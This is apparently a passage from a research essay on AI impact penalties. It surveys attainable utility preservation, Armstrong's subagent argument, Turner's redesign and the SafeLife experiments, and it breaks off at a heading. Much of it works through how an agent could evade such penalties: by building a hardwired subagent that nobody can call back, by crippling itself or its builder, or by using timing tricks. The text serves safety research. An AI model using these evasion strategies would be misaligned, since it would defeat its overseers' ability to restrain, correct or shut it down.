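Suppose a neighbour is afraid that the agent will attack. The neighbour moves first and can either strike or wait. If it strikes, both get a payoff of 1. If it waits, the agent can keep the peace, which gives each of them 3, or attack, which gives the agent 4 and the neighbour 0. The agent would attack because it gets more that way, so the neighbour strikes. If the agent destroys its only weapon where the neighbour can see it, the neighbour can safely wait, and both get 3.

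The agent has given up 1 bit and gained 2 in payoff, as it did by locking the wheel. A level penalty on empowerment encourages both acts equally, and a penalty on gains in attainable utility for the agent's own payoff discourages both equally. But the other party's payoff rises from 1 to 3 here, whereas it falls from 2 to 1 in chicken. Counting the other party's actions would not reveal this difference, since the neighbour can still strike and the other driver can still go straight. The designer would have to know the other party's goals and measure how well they can achieve them.

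A promise also has to give the other party a reason to respond well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment to a smaller set of actions produces cooperation in this game. An agent that gives up the option to betray only makes itself easy to exploit. Schelling explains that a conditional promise can work if the players move in turn. The second player commits to cooperate if the first does, so the first can safely cooperate.

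Some commitments protect an agent from threats without making the other party worse off. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers an agent that someone might threaten to get an asset from it. Its owner could commit it never to give in, but this harms the threatener and could lead to disaster if she carries out the threat anyway. The owner could instead give the agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares about preventing some relatively harmless act as much as the original harm. The threatener can then threaten that act instead and keep the same bargaining power, if she believes the agent really cares about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes related work on "safe Pareto improvements", which are restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to harm any party.

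A surrogate goal changes what an agent wants but not which actions it can take. A penalty on the agent's level of empowerment therefore gives it no reason to adopt a surrogate goal, but does reward it for making itself unable to give in to threats, which is the more dangerous of the two defences.

Even a commitment meant to reassure can require drastic action. Schelling gives the example of two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes. If neither can trust the other's word, they may have to destroy the island's usefulness to secure the agreement. This resembles flooding the electronics room, except that both parties want the option gone.

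In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and who might attack first to prevent this. One option is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes such a threat difficult or impossible to carry out. For example, the US could build AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities or reliably refuse to use them. Rivals would have to verify this for every system they knew about, and also verify that no secret systems existed. Patell and Guest think both would be very difficult, but that rivals who are unsure of American capabilities and intentions may not need complete reassurance.

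The guarantee would also have to survive changes of government and new generations of AI. A system that could not threaten anyone might still help build a successor that could. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee, but they warn that this would probably mean suppressing people's ability to modify the systems' goals. Designers may need that ability to correct a dangerous mistake, and anyone who controlled the mechanism could use it to lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

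## An agent that hands its abilities to a machine it builds

The problem of successors also arises, in a different form, for a single robot under an option penalty. The penalty covers what that robot could do, but a robot that can handle tools may be able to build another one. In February 2020, five months before he described the blocked move, Armstrong collected a series of arguments about this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. He concluded that a robot can stay weak by the penalty's measure while a machine it has built, which he calls a subagent, acts freely.

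### The grid

The robot can move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, or do nothing. It can also handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three parts to its west fit together into a second robot with the same abilities. The task gives a reward of 1 the first time a robot stands on a blue button in the east. The penalty has one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot stands on a red button. The red button is eight moves from the start, so the robot's attainable utility for that goal is γ⁸, or 0.430 at γ = 0.9.

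Both rewards count no matter which robot presses the button, but the penalty depends only on how soon the builder could get the red button pressed if it tried. The argument relies on this difference. A reader asked whether the builder itself would have to stand on the blue button. Armstrong answered that, if so, the machine could suitably cripple the builder and then carry it there.

### Comparing each step with doing nothing

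Under the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty, so only the building stage can incur one. Once the machine is running, the builder is never penalised if it does nothing, whatever the machine does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in the series, points out that this loophole defeats every measure of impact, including those that have nothing to do with the agent's options.

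Armstrong's builder gets through that stage by assembling the machine without legs, then programming it, and attaching the legs last. The program tells the machine to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Suppose the red button is two moves from the builder. Throughout the work, the builder can get the button pressed soonest by walking there, and the two idle turns stop the machine from getting in its way or arriving first. The builder's attainable utility never changes, so it never incurs a penalty.

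If the red button is further away, the machine needs a more elaborate program. Attainable utility depends on what would happen if the builder set out to press the button, so the machine has to be careful only in that case. In Armstrong's design, the machine then helps or hinders the builder just enough to keep attainable utility where it was. It acts freely as soon as the builder does anything else, which the builder always does.

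The full version of AUP closes part of this gap by simulating further ahead with the agent idle. The builder also stays idle in reality after finishing the machine, so the machine cannot tell the simulation from reality, and its later behaviour counts in the comparison. In an earlier version of Armstrong's post, the builder would spin on the spot to signal that the machine was free. A reader objected that the spin would incur a penalty, because the future after it would look very different from the future after waiting, and Armstrong corrected the post. The machine can escape entirely only if the builder's policy in the simulation differs from its actual policy. When the builder is idle in both, the stepwise baseline works like an inaction baseline that starts when the builder makes the machine.

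### Comparing with never having acted

The grid doesn't change if the robot never acts, so the inaction baseline compares the robot's attainable utility with γ⁸ at every step. An increase-only penalty is zero as long as the robot stays at least eight moves from the red button, but the direct route to the blue button passes closer than that. If the penalty weight is high, the robot's best plan without a machine is to take a winding 28-move corridor, which gives the task a value of γ²⁸.

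A machine that goes straight to the blue button needs nine moves, so building it saves time if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. If construction takes five turns, the task is worth 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229 instead of 0.9²⁸ = 0.052. On its way, the machine passes directly above the red button, where its own attainable utility for pressing that button would be 0.9. But the penalty uses the builder's attainable utility, which is still 0.430 because the builder is eight moves from the red button.

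This works only if the builder gives up control of the machine. If the machine obeyed a shout of "go south", the builder could have the red button pressed in one turn. The builder's attainable utility would then jump to 0.9, and it would be penalized for the difference of 0.47. The builder also has to fix the machine's program early and make it hard to change, because being able to reprogram a nearly finished machine might add to the builder's power.

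The penalty still limits what the machine can do. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor and any robot has to cross it to reach the blue one. As the machine approached, the builder could get the red button pressed just by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise towards 1. With a high penalty weight, the builder would do better to send the machine the long way round. The machine may go arbitrarily close to the red button, provided it does not press it. Armstrong describes this as a shift from a rule against having the power to do something to a rule against doing it.

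He shows how the two rules differ with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The machine can walk straight across, waiting on the button for one extra turn to make the number even. The builder would be penalized for taking that route, even if it also planned to wait, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would do whatever earns the auxiliary reward, and waiting the extra turn does not earn it.

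A rule against pressing one button may leave the machine with a lot of power. In Armstrong's original example, glowing squares along a corridor give any robot that reaches one the ability to teleport, and a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. The penalty keeps the builder two moves away from the squares. The machine goes straight to a square and teleports to the blue button. It is still forbidden to press the red button, but it has gained the power that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

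### Giving up the only legs

In the examples so far, the builder's own body stays intact. Armstrong then removes the spare legs from the grid, so the builder has to give the machine its own. The red button is now 15 moves away, so the builder's attainable utility before it gives them up is 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206. Once the builder has no legs and the machine ignores it, it can no longer get the button pressed, and its attainable utility falls to 0.

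An increase-only penalty does not count this loss. A decrease-only penalty with the inaction baseline is 0.206 at every step, a discounted total of 2.06 at λ = 1, while the task is worth at most 1. The machine could delay this penalty by going to the red button itself. As long as it is on course to arrive within 15 turns, the builder has lost nothing, because the builder would get the auxiliary reward by waiting. But the button gives the reward only once, so after the machine presses it, the builder's attainable utility stays at 0 and the penalty starts to accumulate.

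The stepwise baseline protects much less. The builder would incur the 0.206 penalty only once, when it gave its legs away, and a machine that reached the blue button within 14 turns would earn more than that.

If the machine still obeys the builder, there is no loss to penalize, even under the inaction baseline. A builder without legs can get the red button pressed by ordering the machine to press it, provided the machine is near enough. It can also send the machine straight past the red button to the blue one without a penalty. So a decrease-only penalty stops the builder from making itself powerless, but not from ruining its own body.

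Under an absolute penalty, the machine must preserve the builder's attainable utility without increasing it. Armstrong also finds a program for this. Suppose the red button is again eight moves away when the builder gives up its legs. The machine stays within eight squares of the button, ready to go there on the builder's order, but it always takes exactly eight turns to arrive. The attainable utility is γ⁸ before and after. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card to withdraw more at any time.

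In the teleporting example, the machine can even take the builder apart. Under an increase-only penalty, it needs no further precaution, and the builder helps. Under an absolute penalty, the machine first commits to teleporting to the red button, after a suitable delay, if the builder ever asks. The builder never asks, but the possibility of asking keeps its attainable utility up. In Armstrong's extreme case, a robot is boxed up inside its own machine, which is in effect the same robot with fewer restrictions. The robot never says anything, and the machine has committed to obey it only in circumstances that will not arise.

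A level penalty creates an even stronger incentive for this kind of handover, although Armstrong does not discuss one. A robot that would lose a large task reward by jamming its own wheels has a reason to keep them working. If it can build a machine to do the task, it can jam its wheels and still collect the reward, however valuable the task is. The machine must not take orders from the robot, because its responses would count towards the robot's empowerment.

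### Which penalties the machine defeats

Armstrong's mathematical version of the argument rests on a comparison of three quantities. For any auxiliary goal, and with the machine's program fixed:

what the two robots actually achieve ≤ what the builder could achieve ≤ what the two could achieve together

The builder could always act as it actually does, so it could achieve at least what the two robots actually achieve. But it has to take the machine's program as given. If both robots were free to pursue the goal, they could do at least as well, and perhaps far better.

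The penalty applies to what the builder could achieve. By keeping this low, an increase-only penalty also limits what the robots actually achieve, but it puts no limit on what they could achieve together. By keeping it high, a decrease-only penalty guarantees that the two together do not lose the ability either. The results under each baseline are:

| Penalty | Each step compared with doing nothing | Compared with never having acted |
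|---|---|---|
| Change, increase-only | Defeated | Mostly defeated |
| Change, decrease-only | Defeated | Holds |
| Change, absolute | Defeated | Holds for losses, mostly defeated for gains |
| On changes in the world, whoever could cause them | Defeated | Holds |

The middle column assumes that the builder can finish the machine without a penalty and that the designer does not simulate further ahead. If the builder is idle in the simulation, the right-hand column applies from the moment the machine is built.

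The last row covers methods such as "twenty billion questions", which Naiff and Goel describe in their review. The designer lists billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the agent if these facts differ from what they would have been without it. The penalty applies whether the agent or a machine it builds changes the closing price. Naiff and Goel also restate Armstrong's result about gains and losses. They add that the agent must not control the machine when it starts to act, and that the machine may need some restrictions to keep the building stage free of penalties, but they think these restrictions will be loose.

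Relative reachability penalises losses, so it still works under the inaction baseline. AUP loses most of its intended effect of limiting an agent's power. Armstrong calls this outcome unfortunate because an agent can use the machine to become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker.

He concludes more generally that if a penalty depends on an agent's possible future actions, the agent can evade it by restricting those actions, even without building a machine. It can do this physically, by changing its program, or by closing off some future possibility. In the grid with the inaction baseline, a robot that stopped itself from turning while walking could go directly to the blue button. It would pass the red one without ever being able to reach it, much as the robot with the blocked move did.

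That example works under an increase-only penalty, but an absolute penalty would penalize the robot for the drop in its attainable utility when it gave up turning. An agent can avoid this penalty by building a machine, because it can choose the machine's restrictions much more finely, down to how many turns the machine takes to carry out an order. This makes building a machine more useful to the agent than disabling part of itself.

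### A machine that nobody can call back

A robot that builds a free machine, unlike one that drops a key down a drain, adds a second robot to the world with the same task and fewer limits. The builder's penalty could be zero even if the machine had very large effects.

The penalty on gains also favours the kind of machine that is hardest to correct. A machine that the builder could redirect or reprogram would add to the builder's attainable utility, so the builder does better to hardwire the program and give up control. If the designers later found a mistake in the task reward, correcting the builder would not affect the machine. The obedient machine built under an absolute penalty would not help them much either, since it need only obey orders that serve an auxiliary goal.

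The off-switch would not help either. *The subagent problem is really hard* grants that designers can easily install a switch and can motivate an AI to let them press it. But once the AI has created subagents to carry out its task, switching off the original achieves little, and people have to control or destroy the subagents instead. The builder in Armstrong's grid does not need to protect its own switch, since it would stand still anyway. A test that only checked whether it left the switch alone would count it as safe.

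Soares and colleagues avoided this gap in their definition of corrigibility by requiring that any machines the agent builds also obey shutdown commands. Their worry, which *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes, was that an agent that cares only about its normal goal until somebody presses the shutdown button might create child agents that would resist shutdown, or commit itself in ways that make it harder to change course afterward. A penalty measured only on the builder's options does not cover the child agents' obedience unless that obedience affects those options.

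### Building without a penalty

The building stage is the part of the argument most open to criticism, as Armstrong acknowledges. In the grid, three parts lie within reach and fit together in a few turns, but real construction would use up materials, time and energy that the builder could have put towards its auxiliary goals. Armstrong notes that the machine may have to make up for the resources spent on it, and that a badly placed machine could block the builder's path. People might also notice a robot building another robot and stop it, whatever penalty the builder was under.

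He replies that nobody has proved such a machine impossible, so a superintelligent agent should usually find a way to build one. This is a weak argument about any particular agent. The agents in the AUP experiments, for example, had no means of building anything. The argument is more persuasive as a warning against relying on the penalty to control agents far more capable than their designers.

Another reader objected that if the builder can build machines, its attainable utility before it starts already includes the machines it could build for each auxiliary goal. A machine made for a single simple goal may be easier to build than a powerful general one. Using the parts for the general machine could then reduce the builder's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal, and an absolute penalty would count that reduction. This doesn't happen in Armstrong's grid, because a second robot wouldn't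 help press a single button that the builder can reach just as fast.

The designer could also choose auxiliary goals that a machine is bound to affect. A commenter under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* suggested a goal that rewards being in any state except the one before the machine existed. If the designer simulates further ahead, the future with the machine contains a different state at least once, so the builder incurs a penalty. The commenter concluded that a builder can avoid the penalty only by building machines that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, which limits the problem.

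Armstrong replied that building the machine has to incur a larger penalty than other ways of doing the task, because designers will set the penalty weight low enough for the agent to do something useful. Building the machine may instead incur a smaller penalty, because the machine can control the auxiliary rewards so precisely. The commenter's goal doesn't settle this, because it would also penalise ordinary work. A robot that moved a chair and left it there would also end up in a different state.

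### Many auxiliary goals

Armstrong's example has one auxiliary goal, while Turner and colleagues used 30. The machine has to keep the builder's attainable utility close to the baseline for every goal, and Armstrong agrees that this imposes many constraints. He points out that he found suitable programs himself in some cases, and that an intelligent machine would have far more ways to satisfy the constraints. The machine also doesn't have to reduce the total penalty to zero, only below what it would be otherwise.

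The constraints are easier to meet than one might expect from their number, because attainable utility is calculated separately for each of the 30 goals. The machine only has to recognise which goal its builder is pursuing and respond suitably.

A reader thought this made the definition circular, because the machine's actions depend on which of the builder's actions is best for the goal, which depends on what the machine does. Armstrong answered that the builder knows the program it wrote and can take the machine's response into account. The builder could also let the machine read the builder's mind. The reader replied that the usual formal model, which keeps an agent's thoughts separate from the world, does not cover this, though another version might achieve the same effect. Armstrong's simpler answer for the single red button was to wire the machine to get out of the way if the builder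 starts to move.

The limit on what the machine actually does may not be very strict either. A builder pursuing one of the random goals from the AUP experiments could look for a state worth nearly 1, the maximum, and stay there. A machine doing something else would pass through states worth about 0.5 on average, so it could do a great deal before its results on that goal exceeded what the builder could have attained. This is a rough estimate, and a goal chosen to track a particular kind of harm would restrict the machine more.

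### What counts as a subagent

The obvious repair, adding the machine's attainable utility to the builder's, would require the designer to specify in advance which objects count as subagents and what else each of them could have done. Armstrong asks what the attainable utility of a boulder would be if the builder set it rolling past the red button. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning south, just as its program keeps a hardwired machine from doing so, and the laws of physics determine both paths. A rule that covers the machine but not the boulder has to distinguish between them, and Armstrong suspects that there is no general way to do this.

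A partial definition of a subagent could make matters worse. *Tackling the subagent problem: preliminary analysis* warns that it would just give the AI a reason to create a subagent that falls slightly outside the definition. An AI forbidden to build robots could still set up a row of falling dominoes or persuade a person to press the button.

The commenter who proposed the extra auxiliary goal thought that designers did not need a definition, because they only have to recognise the state before the machine exists. This avoids having to classify the machine, but it no longer distinguishes a free robot from a moved chair. Another reader considered penalising any rise in how well the auxiliary goals are achieved, without comparing it to what the agent could have done. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at those goals, because the penalty would not distinguish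 people from subagents. Turner's later fix needs no definition because it applies the penalty to the agent's power over its own goal.

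## Penalising only gains in power over the agent's own goal

Turner published this redesign on 27 February 2020, three days after Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. An agent that maximises a reward R gathers power so that it can get more R. Turner reasoned that a heavy enough penalty on becoming more able to get R would remove this motive.

The earlier version of AUP measured power through auxiliary goals. Turner considered survival a fairly good auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. Hoarding resources, avoiding deactivation and taking over the world all help an agent stay on, so they would raise the penalty. But the agent could build a machine, as in Armstrong's examples, to watch it and keep its prospects of staying on at their original level whenever it started to pursue survival. The agent could then gain any amount of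 power to achieve its real goal without a penalty.

### Four changes to the formula

Suppose a robot earns a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal square nine moves away, with γ = 0.996 as in the earlier AUP experiments. The reward comes with the ninth move, so the robot's value at the start is γ⁸ = 0.968. Each step of delay lowers this value by about 0.004.

Turner first replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own reward, R. The penalty then depends on |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|, where both terms are computed for R. This removes the gap that the watching machine exploited.

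It also creates a new fault by penalising the agent for earning reward. Q(s, a) includes the reward from the current step, so a robot that earned 0.5 by wiping a table would be penalised for it even if it was no more powerful afterwards. Turner therefore left out the immediate reward and compared only the value of the states that follow. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to collect as much reward as it can in a single step.

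The third change was to how the penalty was scaled. AUP had divided it by Q(s, ∅), which grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the most powerful agents had their penalties reduced the most. Turner thought this was the wrong way round. An agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum by being more useful to its designers, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. He divided instead by V(s) − Q(s, ∅), which is what the agent loses by idling for one step and then acting optimally.

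In the example, the new scale makes the penalty about 250 times as large. The robot's first move leaves it with a future worth 0.0039 more than if it had idled. Dividing that by Q(s, ∅), which is 0.965, gives a penalty of 0.004λ. Idling for one step also loses the robot 0.0039, so dividing by that loss instead gives a penalty of about λ. Turner wanted this effect because the one-step comparison otherwise barely penalises an agent for stopping people from shutting it down in five minutes' time. The agent's advantage over idling is tiny, but the new divisor is also tiny, so the penalty is no longer negligible.

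With that scale, a penalty on losses becomes unworkable. The robot's last move uses up the only reward, so the value of its future falls to 0, whereas it would be 1 if the robot waited. Idling for a step instead would lose the robot only 0.004. The penalty for finishing the job is therefore λ × 1/0.004 = 250λ, while the reward is 1. Turner's fourth change was to penalise only increases. He added that many cautious plans lower an agent's attainable utility, and that designers want the agent to be free to follow them.

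The complete formula is:

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

- R(s, a) is the reward for the task.
- s′ is the next state if the agent takes action a, and s″ is the next state if it does nothing.
- V is the attainable utility for R, so the numerator is the power the agent gains over its own goal by acting, and any loss counts as 0.
- The denominator is the loss from idling for one step. If it is 0, doing nothing is already optimal and the agent does nothing.

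Turner says that the penalty is generally no larger than λ. On the robot's walk it is λ/γ, which is slightly larger.

### Why it seemed to close the loopholes

An agent can become more powerful without becoming better at surviving, so a penalty based on its ability to survive could miss some gains in power. A penalty based on its ability to get R covers every gain in that ability by definition, and Turner put most of his confidence in this. He also considered the objection that the agent maximises the penalised reward rather than R, so its ability to get the penalised reward might rise sharply while its ability to get R stayed the same. The penalised reward is R minus a penalty that is never negative, so the agent can always attain at least as much R as penalised reward. This limits the rise, but Turner noted that the attainable penalised reward could still increase until it equalled the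 attainable R.

He thought the same reasoning dealt with machines that an agent builds to cancel its penalty. Such a machine would have to make acting and idling equally good for the agent at every later step. The agent would then have lost its ability to do any better at R, so it would seem to have no reason to build the machine.

A reader replied that both terms in the comparison concern only the builder's actions. The machine only has to cripple the builder, so that all the builder's actions have the same result, and then maximise R itself.

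At each step, the penalty compares what the agent can attain after acting with what it could have attained after doing nothing. It does not compare the agent's present prospects with its earlier ones. Those prospects can therefore rise without limit and without penalty, as long as they would have risen just as much had the agent done nothing.

### The check in the off-switch grid

Turner tried the formula in Correction, the grid in which the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch. The earlier model-free version disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less, while the new one did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. The new formula no longer penalised finishing the level, but the agent held back at higher values of λ because the formula penalised moving optimally towards the goal.

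We can roughly reproduce that figure. On a nine-move walk, the first eight moves each incur a penalty of λ/γ and the last incurs none. The discounted penalties total 7.92λ, so the walk is worth 0.968 − 7.92λ, which is positive only if λ is below 0.122. For an eight-move walk, the limit is 0.140.

This calculation involves no off-switch, and adding one leaves the penalty at λ/γ. If idling for one more step would mean shutdown, acting preserves the whole future that idling would lose, so the numerator and denominator grow together. At λ = 0.2, the robot would leave the switch alone, but it would also refuse to walk nine moves across an empty room. The lower threshold is therefore poor evidence that the formula specifically penalises resistance to correction.

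Rohin Shah proved more generally that if the reward depends only on the state, the world is deterministic and idling is never optimal, then each step of any optimal plan after the first incurs a penalty of λ/γ. He concluded that the total penalty is infinite, but only because he didn't discount it. With discounting, a plan that is optimal from the first step incurs a total of λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or 251λ at γ = 0.996, while a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 250. Shah's main objection, that crossing a room and taking over the planet incur the same penalty per step, still holds. The formula therefore limits how well the agent performs rather than how much power it gains.

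He then tried a constant scale. If idling leaves the world unchanged and the agent never does worse than idle, the penalties add up, apart from a fixed amount, to a level penalty on V(s). So a change penalty on gains can turn into a penalty for being in a good position. For self-disabling, it differs from an ordinary level penalty in that the agent gets nothing back when it makes its own position worse, because the numerator can't go below 0.

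Turner defended the underlying idea by analogy to a factory owner who tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month and threatens to fire him if he expands the factory's capacity. Shah asked whether the manager may repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. He was unsure which of these would count as expanding capacity. Turner said these were good questions and left them for a later post.

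Krakovna objected that one small grid is not a proper test. She suspected that the agent would either do nothing or ignore the penalty, depending on λ. To test this, she proposed an environment where an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. At some value of λ, the formula would have to make the agent put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, and not just switch from doing nothing to taking over as λ falls.

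### Self-disabling without a penalty

If the robot wrecks its own wheels nine moves from the goal, the penalty before the fourth change would have been 250λ, because the robot loses all its future value and the formula divides that loss by the value of a single step. Under the final formula there is no penalty, and the robot gives up only the reward it would have earned.

That alone doesn't give the robot a reason to disable itself, because standing still also incurs no penalty and leaves the robot free to act later. Disabling itself benefits the robot only if doing so lets it collect a reward with fewer penalties.

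Suppose that a conveyor belt runs from the robot to the goal. The journey takes ten steps, one more than walking, and getting on crushes the robot's wheels for good. After boarding, the robot is nine steps from its reward, exactly as it would be if it had stood still, so boarding incurs no penalty. From then on nothing it does makes any difference, so it incurs none during the ride. At λ = 0.1 the totals are:

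| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wreck wheels and stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 0.968 | 0.792 | 0.176 |
| Take the belt and lose the wheels | 0.965 | 0 | 0.965 |

The robot takes the belt at any λ above about 0.0005.

Later work can deter the robot from wrecking itself. Suppose a job at the goal needs working wheels and incurs no penalty because it leaves the robot's future prospects unchanged. Let F be the job's value, measured from the step after the robot arrives. At λ = 0.1, the robot wrecks itself if F is below about 0.82 and walks if F is higher. A reward of only 0.003 a step for ever is worth 0.82 to this robot, so even a little steady work is enough to keep a patient agent from wrecking its wheels, but a robot built for a single errand has no later work to deter it.

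The fourth change matters if F is 0.5 but not if F is 0. If F is 0.5, the robot loses a third of its prospects by boarding the belt. A penalty on losses would have been 8.3 at λ = 0.1, but the final formula gives no penalty. If F is 0, a penalty on losses would not have stopped the robot either, because it loses nothing it has a use for. The earlier AUP would usually have penalised the broken wheels through its auxiliary goals, since a robot that cannot move is worse at most things. That protection was lost when the penalty began measuring only the agent's own goal, and the fourth change then removed the penalty on losses.

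Turner described a version of this problem in a footnote, where he said that probably one of the main remaining problems with the formula was the agent's incentive to smooth out changes in attainable utility and "generally commit to perpetual inaction" as early as possible. The robot on the belt has made that commitment and still collects its reward. Turner also conceded that an agent might build a machine to even out small changes during a harmless plan, though he saw plenty of other ways to even them out and no clear reason for the machine to be all-powerful.

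Another reader found that the penalty's divisor can give the agent an incentive to give up options. Suppose that at one moment the agent can secure a future worth 0.9, secure one worth 0.3, or lose both by idling. The divisor is then about 0.9, so choosing the smaller future incurs only a third of λ. If the smaller future were the only one available, choosing it would incur the whole of λ. If the larger future would take eight more steps at full penalty, then at λ = 0.1 and ignoring discounting, it is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 after penalties, and the smaller one is worth 0.27. The agent therefore has a reason to arrange a moment when it must secure either future or lose both, and then give up the larger one. The reader gave the example of an agent that sacrifices its chance of colonising distant galaxies to reduce the penalty for taking total control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that the danger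 depends on how far reasonable plans are from catastrophic ones, and that experiments could partly settle the question.

Dropping the penalty for losses also affects other people. Turner was designing for superintelligent agents, which he thought might have their largest effects by seeking power, and he agreed that the approach was wildly unsuitable for other problems, such as a benchmark for ordinary side effects. Krakovna replied that a superintelligent agent could also cause a catastrophe without seeking power. She imagined an AI whose job is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The formula penalises it for reading biology textbooks, which makes it better at the job, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, which doesn't. A drastic, irreversible act incurs no penalty if it doesn't help the agent's own goal, so the agent needs only a small reason to carry it out.

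### Armstrong's objection and Turner's reply

Turner published the redesign along with an objection Armstrong had raised in private correspondence, that an agent that has built an unconstrained machine can still avoid every later penalty by doing nothing. But under the new formula, each step of building a powerful machine ought to improve the agent's prospects and so incur a penalty.

Armstrong's answer relied on timing, and Turner credited another forum member, Ofer, with pointing out the problem first. Suppose the machine takes five turns to build. If the builder finishes on time, the machine is programmed to hold the builder still for one turn before it starts to maximise R. If the builder has paused for a turn and finishes late, the machine starts at once. Both routes reach the same point at the same time, so carrying on is never worth more than pausing, and no step of the construction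 incurs a penalty. The slow conveyor belt also uses one wasted step to make acting look no better than idling.

Replacing the no-op with a random action doesn't obviously help. Turner thought that almost any baseline action would work, unless it systematically helped the agent get more R. A reader hoped that a random baseline would at least force the builder to give its machine random orders, but then realised that a builder with many possible actions could arrange for most of them to leave the machine maximising R. On the belt, a random action achieves the same as doing nothing.

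Armstrong later added that the machine was only a clear illustration of his general objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. An agent that restricts its own future actions redefines V, the quantity the new formula measures. Turner replied, "I basically agree", and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive.

The objection also undermines Turner's plan for choosing λ, which was for designers to start with a high weight and lower it slowly until the agent did something useful. This works if the gap in penalty between reasonable and catastrophic plans is wide enough. Suppose that every catastrophic plan incurs at least ten times the penalty of any reasonable one, and that the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in value on a scale from 0 to 1. Turner's theorem then guarantees that designers can cut λ to a third of the level at which a reasonable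 plan first becomes best without a catastrophic plan becoming best. But the agent can choose a plan with no penalty at any λ, so if a penalty-free machine could do serious harm, starting with a high λ would give designers no warning.

Turner nevertheless expected that a design change would solve the problem. People had repeatedly said that some flaw doomed AUP, and design changes had repeatedly fixed those flaws. He invoked Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four repairs, for example, that would be 5/6. He granted that this flaw had survived all the other improvements and that this was some evidence it was harder to fix, but he did not consider the evidence strong. He also thought the idea of pursuing a goal without becoming more able to pursue it was simple and natural enough to have a clean formula.

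Armstrong used the same rule to argue the opposite, since people had repeatedly announced that an impact measure would work and he had repeatedly broken it. He hoped that AUP could be made to work for superintelligent agents but expected that it couldn't. A third reader pointed out that a run of successful patches is evidence of more problems to come as well as more patches. This seems a fair criticism of both forecasts, since the rule assumes that all flaws are equally hard to fix, and the ones that survive longest are likely to be the hardest. The timing trick is better evidence than either track record because it shows a specific way around the formula.

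Turner was less confident than his use of Laplace's rule suggests. In the comments on the post, he thought it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution exists, though he had not yet thought very hard about finding one. He also accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he would like.

There appears to be no later published design that removes the agent's incentive to restrict itself. Turner ended the series by saying that he was not very excited about using such measures to restrain advanced AI and valued the research mainly for clarifying the concepts. He has since added a notice to these posts warning that they treat a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. He now considers this a misconception, because reward changes the agent during training and need not become what the agent pursues. If he is right, a trained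 agent might never look for the conveyor belt, but its designers also could not rely on the penalty to restrain it.

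## Experiments with agents trained to limit or share power

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trained agent will disable itself to escape a penalty on its own options. The closest experiments used related penalties or rewards in environments where the agents had little or no means of damaging themselves. One of them comes with calculations about off-switches and commitments, which we can check.

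### AUP in a larger game

After the small-grid experiments of 2019, Turner tested AUP in SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that can move in four directions, create or destroy a living cell beside it, or do nothing. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids.

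The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or for removing red ones. Turner counted any disturbance of green cells as a side effect, which the reward did not account for. He used the original AUP penalty without scaling and with only one auxiliary goal. He let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the game into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. He trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain. The agent then trained under the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight, λ, rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

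The table compares the AUP agent with one that Turner trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Task reward | Disturbance of green cells |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state protected the green cells better in some static levels. When new cells appeared at random, the agent under that penalty wandered and usually received no reward.

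At λ = 0.5 the AUP agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. It kept every ability it had but did nothing, which never incurs a penalty. An observer could mistake this for self-disabling. No action in the game damaged the agent or switched it off. The agent could perhaps have shut itself in behind crates, but Turner does not report looking for this.

Adding a self-damaging action to SafeLife would not have made it a good test either. AUP's absolute penalty discourages an agent from wrecking itself, so in theory the agent would not take the action. Turner also froze the second network before the penalised training began, so jamming the agent's controls would have changed the penalty only if the jam was visible on the screen and the network had already learned its effect.

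### Penalising a teammate's power

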